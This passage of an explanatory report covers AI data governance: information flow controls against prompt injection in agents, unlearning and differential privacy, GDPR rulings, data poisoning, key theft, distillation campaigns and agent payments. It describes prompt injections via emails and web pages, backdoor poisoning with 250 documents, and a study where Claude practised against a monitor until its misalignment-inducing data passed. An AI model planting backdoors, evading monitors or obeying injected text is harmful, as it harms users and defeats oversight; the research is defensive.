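| Ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

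With another model, o4-mini, Prudentia reduced approvals from FIDES's 36.8 to 19.2, while the share of tasks completed fell slightly from 75.7% to 73.2%.

These tests assume that people approve harmless actions and stop harmful ones. But a hurried user might endorse an email without noticing a hidden instruction, which the agent could then carry out without asking again. An endorsement therefore deserves more attention than an ordinary approval, and the software should show the user all of the text, including anything the sender tried to hide.

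*Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that users approve about 93% of permission requests in Claude Code and pay less attention as the requests accumulate. Many of those approvals were probably correct, but the falling attention fits NIST's warning about consent fatigue.

Flowsh applies information flow control to agents that run commands on a computer. A command's effects are hard to predict, so Flowsh runs it in a sandbox and records which files and websites it uses. Flowsh holds back changes to files until it has checked the labels. A network request can't be undone, so Flowsh checks it before sending it. Flowsh also stores labels with the files, so if an agent saves a secret to a file, the same restrictions apply when the agent opens that file in a later session.

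Kim and colleagues compared Flowsh with a permissive sandbox that asked for approval whenever it couldn't guarantee that an action was safe. On 17 office-style tasks, Flowsh cut approvals per completed task by a factor of 5.8, but its completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for command-line work, it cut approvals per completed task by a factor of 22.5, with a completion rate 9.7 percentage points lower. None of 19 prompt injection attacks succeeded when Flowsh ran without asking for approvals, even though the researchers let the attacker control everything the model wrote after the injection.

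Developers can already try some of this. Microsoft has added information flow control to its Agent Framework. It is also an experimental option in GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding assistant, though it doesn't yet cover all of the assistant's tools. GitHub's tool server labels files from private projects as private and trusted, and files from public projects as public and untrusted. The retailer would need a different combination of labels, because its customers' emails are both private and untrusted.

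To add a tool with Microsoft's experimental gateway, a developer has to describe the tool's output, write code that passes on the labels and choose a policy. The refund assistant has only a few tools, so the retailer's programmers could do this by hand. An assistant that searches a whole company's emails, files and chats would also need correct reader lists for all of them, including the forgotten salary spreadsheet.

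## What can data governance do once data is in the weights?

Labels and permission checks work only while each piece of data stays where software can find it. Suppose the retailer has fine-tuned its assistant on 20,000 old customer emails, including one in which customer 881 gave a home address and mentioned a hand injury. The customer now asks the retailer to delete everything it holds about them. A programmer can delete the email from the archive with one command, but no equivalent command removes its information from the model's weights.

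### Why there is no row to delete

During training, software takes a few texts at a time and adjusts the weights so that the model predicts those texts slightly better. One email can change billions of weights by a tiny amount each, and all the other emails change the same weights.

Nobody can simply subtract the email's effect later, because the size of each change to a weight depends on the changes before it. Suppose a single weight starts at 0 and moves halfway towards the value of each record in turn. If the records are 8, 4 and 6, the weight moves to 4, stays at 4 and ends at 5. The first record added 4, and subtracting 4 from 5 leaves 1. But if training had skipped that record, the weight would have moved to 2 and then to 4. A programmer can work out the right answer for one weight, but for billions of weights that affect one another, the only sure method is to repeat the training without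 the record.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, describes the same difficulty in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The EDPB says that models don't usually contain records that anyone could isolate, but that personal data may remain "absorbed" in the weights and people may be able to extract it.

### Memorisation, extraction and membership inference

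A model has memorised a text if somebody can learn from the model that the text was in its training data. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce the text exactly or almost exactly. In membership inference, an attacker already has a text or record and tries to find out whether the model trained on it. Membership inference can also be harmful. If a clinic fine-tuned a model on letters from its patients, anyone who could show that a letter was in the training data would know that its writer was a patient. Both attacks target the training data, unlike attempts to copy the model itself through its outputs.

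The standard extraction test gives a model 50 tokens (words or word fragments) from a training text and checks whether the model reproduces the next 50 exactly. Carlini and colleagues extracted training data from a language model in 2021, and in 2023 Nasr and colleagues got ChatGPT to print training text with simple, repetitive prompts.

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract whole books from four commercial models on sale in 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book, asked it to continue word for word, and kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 76.8% of the first Harry Potter book and Grok 3 produced 70.3%, both without a jailbreak. Claude 3.7 Sonnet complied only after 258 random variations of the instruction, but then produced 95.8%. GPT-4.1 took 5,179 variations and stopped after the first chapter, at 4.0%.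 These percentages count only long stretches of nearly identical text.

Customer 881's email is much less likely to be extracted this way than Harry Potter, which is copied and quoted all over the internet. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that another model was known to have memorised, yet most of their experiments on eleven books still in copyright recovered no more than 10% of the text. But fine-tuning often trains on a small dataset several times, which gives a model more chances to memorise an email.

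Membership inference is less reliable. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper, 2025) tested one of the strongest known attacks on models with up to a billion parameters. In practical settings, the attack rated a random training text as more likely to be training data than a random other text less than 70% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%. Attacks on fine-tuned models do only a little better. In one test from *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026), the best attack reached about 72% on the same measure. At a threshold that wrongly identified 1% of other texts as training data, it found 5.3% of the real training texts. An attacker could therefore be fairly confident about a few people but would learn little about most.

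### Removing data before training, or training again

The best time to remove personal data is before training. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft published for consultation in July, recommends that developers define precisely what they collect, skip websites that object, and filter out text with recognisable patterns. Developers can also replace real data with synthetic data. The EDPB's 2024 opinion suggests replacing names with fake ones and leaving time between collection and training so that people can object.

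The retailer could find phone numbers and email addresses by their format. Sentences about a hand injury have no fixed format, so a filter would probably miss some of them. It would be safer to leave out free text that the assistant doesn't need to learn from.

Full retraining without the data removes its influence completely, as long as the starting model never saw it either. This is practical for the retailer, which can repeat the fine-tuning from the supplier's original model without customer 881's emails, perhaps once a month for all the deletion requests it has received. The supplier might have to repeat months of training on thousands of chips to remove one person's blog post.

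### Machine unlearning and output blocking

Machine unlearning is meant to get the same result with less computation, by adjusting a trained model until it behaves as if it had never seen the data. One method, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training step to make the model less likely to produce the unwanted text. Another, called RMU, disrupts the model's internal calculations when the unwanted subject comes up.

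A model can stop giving an answer and still contain most of what it needs to produce it. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) tested this by briefly retraining models from which dangerous knowledge had supposedly been removed. Across four models, 16 of the treated versions regained more than five percentage points of accuracy on questions about that knowledge. Accuracy tended to recover most with the methods that had looked best before retraining. The unlearning method RMU had reduced Zephyr-7B's accuracy almost to the level of guessing, and retraining raised it by 28 points.

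Some of these recoveries are misleading. Gradient ascent had damaged Zephyr so badly that it got only 26% of general questions right. Retraining raised its accuracy on forbidden questions by 17 points, but also raised its general accuracy to 55%, so the retraining was partly repairing general damage to the model.

How much knowledge an attacker can recover also depends on the texts used for retraining. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), retraining on a small number of texts from the forgotten subject, or closely related to it, fully restored the knowledge, while retraining on unrelated texts did not.

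A company can even undo unlearning by accident. Developers often round a model's weights to fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper hardware, and *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) describes how this can bring back forgotten text. The paper's own method held up well on books, but on news articles, rounding raised its score for word-for-word memorisation by 4.7 points to 5.8 and its score for remembered facts by 9.4 points to 28.8. The method in *RepSelect* (2026) did better. In its tests on biology questions, rounding or retraining on harmless text restored at most 0.1 points of the probability of a correct answer, though deliberate retraining on related material was a stronger attack.

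These experiments dealt with whole subjects, books and news articles, so they are only indirect evidence about one customer's address. The attacks also require access to the weights or permission to fine-tune the model, and somebody who can only email the retailer's assistant has neither. Unlearning may therefore be a reasonable stopgap until the next retraining for a model that its owner keeps private, but it is a poor basis for promising deletion from a model that anyone can download.

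Anthropic's alignment blog lists work on confining dangerous knowledge to a small part of a model during training, so that developers can remove that part later. This could work for a subject that developers choose before training, but they can't know at that point which customers will ask for deletion.

Output blocking stops the model's answer if it contains the data, without changing the weights. It is quick to add, and the EDPB lists it among the measures a company can take. But Ahmed and colleagues got past the safeguards of commercial products by trying many variations. The retailer would also have to keep some record of customer 881's address to block it, which is awkward when the customer has asked the retailer to delete it.

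### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits in advance how much a model can reveal about any one record. In the usual method, the software caps how far each text can change the weights in a training step and then adds random noise to the combined change. The guarantee is:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

D and D′ are two training sets that differ in one record, and M is the training procedure. S is any set of possible results, such as all the models that would print customer 881's address when asked. Smaller values of ε (epsilon) and δ (delta) give a stronger privacy guarantee, which is that including a record can't make any result much more likely. This holds whatever the attacker already knows and whatever method they use.

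Google's VaultGemma, a model with a billion parameters, was trained with differential privacy throughout. According to *VaultGemma* (2025), ε was at most 2 and δ was about one in ten billion. Since e² is about 7.4, an event with a one in a million chance if a record is left out of training has at most about a 7.4 in a million chance if the record is included. A membership inference attack that wrongly flags 1% of the records outside the training data can therefore correctly flag at most about 7.4% of those in it. That is more than the 5.3% that the best attack found in the fine-tuning test, where the attackers faced no such limit. But the limit from differential privacy also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

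The guarantee depends on what counts as one record. For VaultGemma, a record was a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google's training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, although most sources contributed a document fewer than three times. Each copy counts separately, so the simplest bound is e⁴, or about 55, for two copies and e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, for seven. A bound of 1.2 million offers practically no protection. If customer 881 had written twelve emails, the retailer would need to treat all twelve as one record.

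Google checked about a million training samples and detected no memorisation in VaultGemma, whereas it did detect some in every other Gemma model it compared. The loss of quality was large:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible ending (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

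Gemma 3 also had a newer training method, so privacy doesn't explain the whole difference between it and VaultGemma. But GPT-2 dates from 2019, and Google itself says VaultGemma performs about as well as ordinary models from about five years earlier.

Private training can also make a model wrong more often. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an older model on Wikipedia articles and had it write articles on the same topics. For recent AI topics, 37.7% of its claims were correct without differential privacy, 33.8% with ε at 16 and 31.6% with ε at 8. The drop at ε = 16 could be due to chance, but the same pattern appeared in articles on science. The noise added during training spreads probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones.

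Some models lose much more than others. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning with differential privacy at ε = 3, rather than without it, cut one score from 0.946 to 0.442 for Llama 3.2 1B, but only from 0.977 to 0.848 for Gemma 2 2B. The retailer would have to test its own model.

For most of what the refund assistant needs, it is simpler for the retailer to keep customers' details in the retrieval store, where they can be deleted, and fine-tune the model only on invented examples of good replies.

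### What European law says about the weights

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, applies to information about identifiable people. Under a 2024 opinion from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. To count as anonymous, it must have an insignificant chance of revealing personal data about the people in its training set, whether through deliberate extraction or ordinary questions. Regulators should consider every method that people are reasonably likely to use to obtain the data. They can require a model that anyone can download to resist these methods better than one that only employees can reach.

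The EDPB's opinion sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant", so neither VaultGemma's ε of 2 nor a failed extraction test settles whether a model is anonymous. But both would be useful evidence, and the EDPB warns that merely claiming anonymity isn't enough.

If a company trained a model unlawfully, a regulator can fine it or order it to erase part of the dataset. If partial erasure isn't possible, the regulator can order the company to erase the whole dataset or even the model, if that would be proportionate. It can consider whether retraining would fix the problem. As part of its own duties, a company that uses somebody else's model should check where the training data came from and whether a court or regulator has found that the supplier broke the law. If the model really is anonymous, unlawful training should not by itself make later use of the model unlawful.

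Courts have since been fairly favourable to AI developers. In May 2025, a court in Cologne allowed Meta to train on users' public posts. According to the law firm Freshfields (2025), the court held that the GDPR's special ban on using data about health or politics does not apply to details people have published about themselves. In March 2026, the Court of Rome annulled a €15 million fine that Italy's regulator had imposed on OpenAI, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*.

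The EU's highest court also narrowed the definition of personal data in *EDPS v SRB*. Lewis Silkin (2025), another law firm, reads the judgment as meaning that data with names replaced by codes may fall outside the GDPR for a recipient who can't identify the people. The retailer might therefore find it easier to send coded records to an outside developer. This would help less with emails, because an address or an unusual injury in the text can still identify somebody.

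Whether weights contain a copy of the training data has come up mainly in copyright cases. A Munich court ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics that its model had memorised. Simmons & Simmons reports in *Do LLMs actually store data?* that the court compared the model to an MP3 file, which also stores a song without being an exact copy. The firm expects the ruling to matter for data protection too. OpenAI has appealed. In July 2026 a Munich court again held that memorised works in a model are infringing copies, Reed Smith reports. But a British court found that the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, don't store the works it was trained on, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *A landmark decision in Munich*.

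These copyright rulings don't decide what happens to customer 881's email. A model could encode the fact that customer 881 injured a hand without containing a single sentence of the email, and that fact would still be personal data. The law may also change. *AI in EU Law* (Hacker, 2026) assesses proposals to amend the GDPR's rules for AI. Ireland's Data Protection Commission disclosed on 4 December, in its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), that it has been in talks with several global technology companies about agents and model training.

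### Poisoned data and provenance records

Data governance also has to protect models from poisoned training data, which attackers can use, for example, to plant a backdoor. The field's main defence is a provenance record, which lists where each dataset came from, who collected it and when, what permission they had, and every later change. The record should also include a hash of each file and a list of the models trained on the dataset.

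Attackers need surprisingly few poisoned documents to plant a backdoor in a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

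For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier research had assumed that attackers needed a fixed share, such as 0.1%, which would have meant about 155,000 documents of the same length. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when Souly and colleagues used fine-tuning to plant a more harmful backdoor that made a model comply with dangerous requests.

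Today's leading models are probably much larger than 13 billion parameters, so the result may not extend to them. Further training on clean text also gradually weakened one of the backdoors. But the retailer should take the finding seriously, because it fine-tunes on emails from the public. The fraudster with forty accounts could send 280 emails by writing seven from each. Nobody knows how many emails it would take to make this assistant approve false claims.

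Screening the emails would catch crude attempts. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, tested screening against a determined opponent. They had Claude write training examples intended to make a small experimental model misaligned, meaning that it behaves in harmful ways its developers didn't intend. The examples had to pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses, and Claude could practise against that monitor. After enough attempts it succeeded, mostly with fiction and role-play. A real attacker would seldom get so much practice, and Anthropic has other defences. Still, the experiment shows that data can pass a good filter and have a harmful effect.

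Even testing a suspicious dataset by training a model on it may not reveal the effect it has when mixed with other data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by another model that had been told to answer in German. The lists contained no German, and each request for a list came from a user called Michael. The trained model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users to the training data, the model answered in German 72% of the time if a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

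The proposed explanation is that Michael's name appeared in every poisoned example, so the model couldn't learn from that data alone whether the behaviour depended on the name or on the task of listing numbers. The clean lists supplied the contrast. Harmful behaviour showed the same effect, though less strongly. In one experiment, adding clean examples raised the share of misaligned answers from 6.7% to 15.7% when the prompt resembled the poisoned examples, but made no difference under an ordinary prompt.

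Souly and colleagues found that clean training weakens a backdoor, which seems to contradict this result, but they added general text after the poisoning. Clarke and colleagues mixed in examples that closely matched the poisoned ones, and they also found that unrelated examples weakened the effect.

A provenance record can catch some kinds of poisoning. If somebody alters a dataset after the retailer approved it, its hash won't match the one on record. The dates can reveal that a web page changed owners between the day a developer listed it and the day they downloaded it. The record can also show that 280 emails came from accounts opened in the same week, and staff can then leave them out or limit how many examples any one source contributes.

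A record of where a text came from can't show that the text is harmless. A poisoned email from a real customer's account has an accurate record, just as a signed model file can contain a backdoor. Separate records for each dataset also can't show how two datasets will affect the model together. The retailer therefore needs to record the exact mixture it trained on and test the finished model, though a test will miss a backdoor if nobody tries its trigger.

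The record is most useful after somebody discovers an attack. If the retailer learns that a group of accounts was fraudulent, it can look up which versions of the assistant were trained on their emails, go back to an earlier version the same day, and repeat the fine-tuning without those emails.

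## How does fraud detection find misuse when each request looks normal?

The retailer has to find a fraud ring before it can remove the ring's emails from its training data. Each of the ring's forty accounts sends one polite email about a cracked kettle from a real order. A clerk who reads the claims one at a time has no good reason to refuse any of them, but comparing the accounts shows that all forty paid with the same three bank cards.

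Fraud teams therefore look beyond the single request to an account's whole history of orders, claims and sign-ins. They also look for a phone or computer used to open several accounts, a payment method that several accounts share, and networks of accounts linked by such details.

### The tools

**Identity checks at sign-up** make each account harder to get. An email address is free, a phone number costs a little, and a passport with a matching face is difficult to produce for many accounts. But an ordinary shop that required a passport would have few customers, and sign-up checks don't stop a thief who takes over an existing account.

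A **rate limit** caps what one account may do in a given period. A **velocity limit** caps the number of events that share a detail, such as claims connected to the same card. A rate limit of two claims per account each month wouldn't affect the ring, because each account makes only one. A velocity limit of five claims per card would stop 25 of the 40.

A **behavioural baseline** is a record of what is normal for an account or for similar accounts. An unusual history is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove fraud. The clerk suspected customer 881 because of three broken kettles in a year. If 2% of orders arrive damaged and customer 881 has placed five, the chance that three or more arrived damaged is about one in 13,000. Yet among 100,000 honest customers with five orders each, about eight would have that many damaged orders. Some may also live at the end of a rough delivery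 route, where damage is more common.

**Graph linking** connects accounts that share a card, a device or an address. If accounts A and B share a card, and B and C share a phone, all three belong to one group, even though A and C share neither. The software has to give less weight to details that many people share. A card on three accounts is a strong link, but 8,000 students may use the same university network. If the software treated both links alike, it could block the whole campus because of one dishonest student.

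**Graduated responses** give the retailer options between paying a refund and refusing it. The retailer can ask for a photograph, hold the refund until a clerk has reviewed it, or lower the account's limits. It can still close accounts in the clearest cases.

### When is it worth blocking someone?

Let p be the probability that a claim is fraudulent, C the cost of blocking an honest customer and L the loss from paying a fraudulent claim. Blocking does harm only if the customer is honest, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C. Paying does harm only if the claim is false, so its expected cost is p × L. Blocking is cheaper when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which simplifies to:

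p > C / (L + C)

If C is $10 and L is $200, the threshold is 10/210, or about 4.8%. The retailer would then refuse a claim with a 5% chance of being false, although 95 out of 100 such customers would be honest. If a wrongly refused customer never comes back and the retailer loses $100, C is $100 and the threshold rises to 33%.

The formula also assumes that the retailer can only pay or refuse. Suppose that asking for a photograph costs $1 per claim in staff time and annoyance, and stops 80% of false claims. Its expected cost is $1 plus a fifth of p × L, or 1 + 40p. With C at $10 and L at $200, the cheapest response becomes:

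| Probability that the claim is false | Cheapest response |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.6% | Pay |
| 0.6% to 18% | Ask for a photograph |
| Above 18% | Refuse |

Having a cheap check raises the threshold for refusal from 4.8% to 18%, which spares many honest customers.

This reasoning works for refunds because the retailer makes thousands of similar decisions and can tolerate some mistakes, but it fails for rare catastrophic harm. Suppose an AI company's customer might use a model for an attack that causes $1 billion of damage, and blocking an honest customer still costs $10. Blocking is then worthwhile once the chance of an attack exceeds about one in 100 million. A fraud team can test an estimate of 5% by checking whether about 50 of 1,000 customers given that estimate turn out to be dishonest. No team has enough cases to test an estimate of one in 100 million, so it can't use the formula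 to decide whom to block.

Most of the damage would also fall on people who aren't the company's customers, and some of it might be irreversible. The company can't set its threshold by accepting a few disasters and learning from them, so it has more reason to withhold the dangerous capability from everyone by default and then decide who may have it.

### Stolen keys and resold access

Programs access a rented model with an API key, and the supplier charges the key's owner. The AI Incident Database describes "LLMjacking" as stealing these keys to hijack models.

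Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a group Microsoft tracks as Storm-2139. The group collected customers' credentials from public sources and used them to access accounts on AI services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. It altered what the services could do and resold access along with instructions for making sexual images of celebrities without their consent. Microsoft divides the group into creators who developed the tools, providers who adapted and supplied them, and users who made the images.

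In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people, and a court order let it seize a website the group depended on. In February 2025 it named four defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Members had begun to blame one another, and suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to accuse others. One email described a proxy that relayed requests for more than 3,500 users.

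Microsoft considers this reaction evidence that legal action is a strong deterrent. It may well have frightened this group, but it didn't end the trade. More than a year later, Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) described resellers still using stolen keys and thousands of accounts they had opened under false identities.

A baseline of normal use for each key could reveal this kind of theft early. The retailer's assistant sends requests about refunds from a few known servers and is busiest during the day. If a reseller used the assistant's key, requests would arrive from an unfamiliar server at all hours, in many languages and on many subjects. The supplier could notice the change even if each request was harmless.

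Revoking the key would stop the thief, but it would also stop the refund assistant. The supplier could first block requests from unfamiliar servers and contact the retailer. The retailer could prevent much of the problem by restricting its key to its own servers, if the supplier offers that setting.

### Running up a victim's bill

The owner of a stolen key may learn of the theft from the bill. Suppose the retailer normally spends $40 a day on its model. A reseller that keeps 200 requests running at once, each lasting ten seconds and costing five cents, would add $60 a minute to the bill. Over an eight-hour night, that comes to $28,800.

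An attacker who only wants to run up costs doesn't need the key. Anyone who can email the assistant can send it thousands of long messages, or a single message that gives it a task that loops. Each message might pass a filter, because asking for a long answer isn't forbidden.

The simplest defence is a spending cap. If the retailer caps its spending at $120 a day, it can't lose more than that in a night. But the assistant stops working when spending reaches the cap, so the attacker can shut it down every day by running up $120 in charges. The retailer also needs smaller limits, such as 20 messages a day per customer and ten tool calls per message, and an alarm when hourly spending triples. Forty linked accounts should share one limit, or the attacker can get around it by opening more accounts.

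### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. AI companies often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. A competitor can do the same by asking a rival's model millions of questions, usually in breach of the rival's terms.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of copying Claude this way. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

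| Laboratory | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use |

That averages roughly 700 exchanges per account, which a programmer with a coding assistant might reach in a few weeks. The prompts could also look ordinary. A typical one asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its full reasoning. The campaigns became apparent because variations of such prompts arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

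The accounts in DeepSeek's campaign shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Unrelated customers would be unlikely to act together like that. But resellers made the pattern harder to find by mixing requests used for copying with other customers' requests. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

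None of the three laboratories had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. The numbers are Anthropic's own, and it used them to argue for export controls on chips, which it already supported. But others have made similar accusations. OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. In September, a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six companies, including the three Anthropic had named.

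The reported scale has grown since February. Lawfare reports that Anthropic, in a letter to US lawmakers, attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to operators affiliated with Alibaba. In its September report, Anthropic put Alibaba's total from May to July at more than 151 million. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent almost 3 million requests a day, over 800 each, enough for an ordinary rate limit to catch.

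A case involving Moonshot was much harder to spot. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded requests from its customers to Claude, presented Claude's answers as its own model's, and saved some of the exchanges for training. It relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six per account per day, which is too few for any sensible rate limit to stop. The requests were also worded naturally because they came from real people doing real work.

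Banning accounts one at a time does little to stop this. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation so it can act against all of them together. It can also require a suspicious user to prove their identity, and bans accounts that fail to do so. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes this check, which requires a physical government ID and sometimes a live selfie. An outside company, Persona, stores them. The check is intrusive for someone who has done nothing wrong, but less harmful than losing the account without a chance to respond.

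The three US agencies recommend watching for accounts that use far more than their subscription would suggest, new accounts that immediately use the maximum, and usage volumes that only a large company would normally need. They also want AI companies, cloud providers and resellers to compare what they see, since a campaign may look small to each of them alone.

More questionably, the agencies recommend subtly altering answers to suspected copiers to make them less useful for training. If the software wrongly suspected an honest customer, that customer would get worse answers without knowing it, and so couldn't appeal. Serious copiers may notice anyway, since they have sophisticated ways of testing for such countermeasures, according to the agencies. Anthropic now has Claude provide a summary of its reasoning, which is less useful for training another model than the full text. This doesn't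 depend on identifying copiers, but honest users see less of the reasoning too.

Account checks can't detect a company that buys transcripts. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought users' exchanges with Claude from data vendors. Those users may not have known that anyone was saving their exchanges.

### Verified access to stronger capabilities

Cybersecurity is the clearest example of the problem of rare catastrophic harm, because a request to find a flaw in a program can come from its owner or from an attacker. In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that OpenAI was focusing less on restricting what models can do and more on checking who gets the most sensitive capabilities. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the company's Astra model, with suitable tools, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways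 to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI and Anthropic now have their models refuse fewer cybersecurity requests from people and organisations they have vetted. OpenAI has two levels, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three.

| Level | Who can get it | Permitted work, for example | Some of the conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue (OpenAI) | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, checking patches | For individuals, an identity check and a physical security key |
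| Daybreak Red (OpenAI) | Organisations with separate approval | Authorised break-in tests, developing exploits | Stronger verification, single sign-on |
| Defense Access (Anthropic) | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response | Identity or business check, multi-factor sign-in |
| Red Team Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, developing exploits | Evidence of security work, background checks |
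| Specialized Access (Anthropic) | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised tests of power grids or flight systems | In-depth review in collaboration with the US government |

The restrictions also depend on the model. On Astra, Daybreak Blue users still get the standard safeguards, and only Red removes some of them. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* adds that an organisation with Red needs further approval for the specialised GPT-6 Cyber model, which by default accepts API requests only from approved network addresses.

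A verified account is worth more to a thief than an ordinary one, so OpenAI and Anthropic also require better protection against theft. Individuals using OpenAI must have a sign-in key that nobody can copy off its physical device. From 15 December, Anthropic will no longer allow long-lived API keys for Defense Access, which would make stolen keys like those Storm-2139 used much less useful.

Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that OpenAI's identity process includes a government ID. But OpenAI recently corrected a technical fault in that process. It removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts and invited their owners to apply again.

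Even a perfect identity check can't show what someone will do next. A qualified tester could use the model to break into a system without permission. Anthropic prohibits extortion and mass destruction of data at every level, and normally requires verified users to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse.

Verification still handles catastrophic risk better than the cost formula, because nobody has to estimate a one in 100 million chance for each account. It also reduces the number of people who can try, makes them easier to find afterwards, and stops them from opening another account after a ban. But some honest researchers can't get access because they lack the right documents or live where the programme isn't available.

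### When the customer is an agent

Agents that buy things for their users are now a mass product, and they weaken several common fraud signals. An honest customer's agent may fill in a form instantly, never move the mouse and connect from a data centre, which is behaviour that might make a shop distrust a visitor. Thousands of unrelated customers may also use agents on the same company's servers, so a shared network is weaker evidence that accounts are linked.

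Existing payment systems assume that a person is directly operating a trusted website or app, and they have no secure way to confirm that an agent is authorized to pay. A shop could block every agent, but that would also turn away honest customers. Google's payment protocol AP2 instead gives the shop signed mandates that record what the customer allowed.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* covers purchases that the user approves on the spot and purchases that an agent makes alone. Suppose customer 881 tells a shopping agent to buy a replacement for the cracked kettle overnight for no more than $70.

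1. The agent drafts two open mandates, which set limits without naming a particular purchase. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the payment mandate covers what it may pay. Both include the agent's public key, which ties them to that agent.
2. A trusted surface, such as a screen in a wallet app, shows the limits to customer 881. If the customer agrees, it produces the signed mandates. AP2 requires ordinary code, not a language model, to run this screen.
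3. The agent finds a kettle for $62, and the retailer sends it a signed checkout listing the item and the price.
4. The agent creates a closed version of each mandate for this purchase. Both contain a hash of the retailer's checkout, and the agent signs them with its own key.
5. The agent sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider, which supplies the means of payment. The provider checks the signatures and the $70 limit, then returns a payment credential for this purchase.
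6. The agent gives the retailer this credential and the checkout mandates. The retailer confirms that the hash matches its own checkout and that the kettle is within the limits. Its payment processor checks that the credential belongs to this purchase and takes the money.
7. The agent receives signed receipts for the checkout and the payment.

If customer 881 is awake, they can approve the finished checkout on the trusted surface instead, and the agent doesn't need the open mandates. PayPal explains that the card issuer can also see from the payment mandate that an agent is involved and whether the customer was present. The issuer then has less reason to mistake a 3 a.m. purchase from a data centre for theft.

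AP2 treats the agent as a possible attacker, and most of its checks take place outside the agent, but one rule depends on the agent following it. To prevent an agent from buying several kettles with one open mandate, AP2 forbids it to reuse the mandate unless the previous attempt was rejected. A hijacked agent might ignore that rule and use the mandate at two shops at once. The credential provider should keep its own record of used mandates and refuse the second payment.

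### Who pays when someone has manipulated the agent?

If hidden text on a web page makes the agent order a $400 coffee machine, the credential provider should refuse the payment, because the mandate allows only $70. If the provider approves it anyway, the signed records will show the mistake, and the provider would have difficulty arguing that the customer should pay.

Suppose the hidden text causes the agent to buy a $69 kettle that is worth $15. The item is a kettle, the price is under $70 and every signature is valid. The mandates show what the customer allowed and what the agent bought, but not the text that misled the agent. In a dispute, they would help the seller more than the customer. Unless the seller, the card issuer or the agent's maker refunds the money, customer 881 loses $54.

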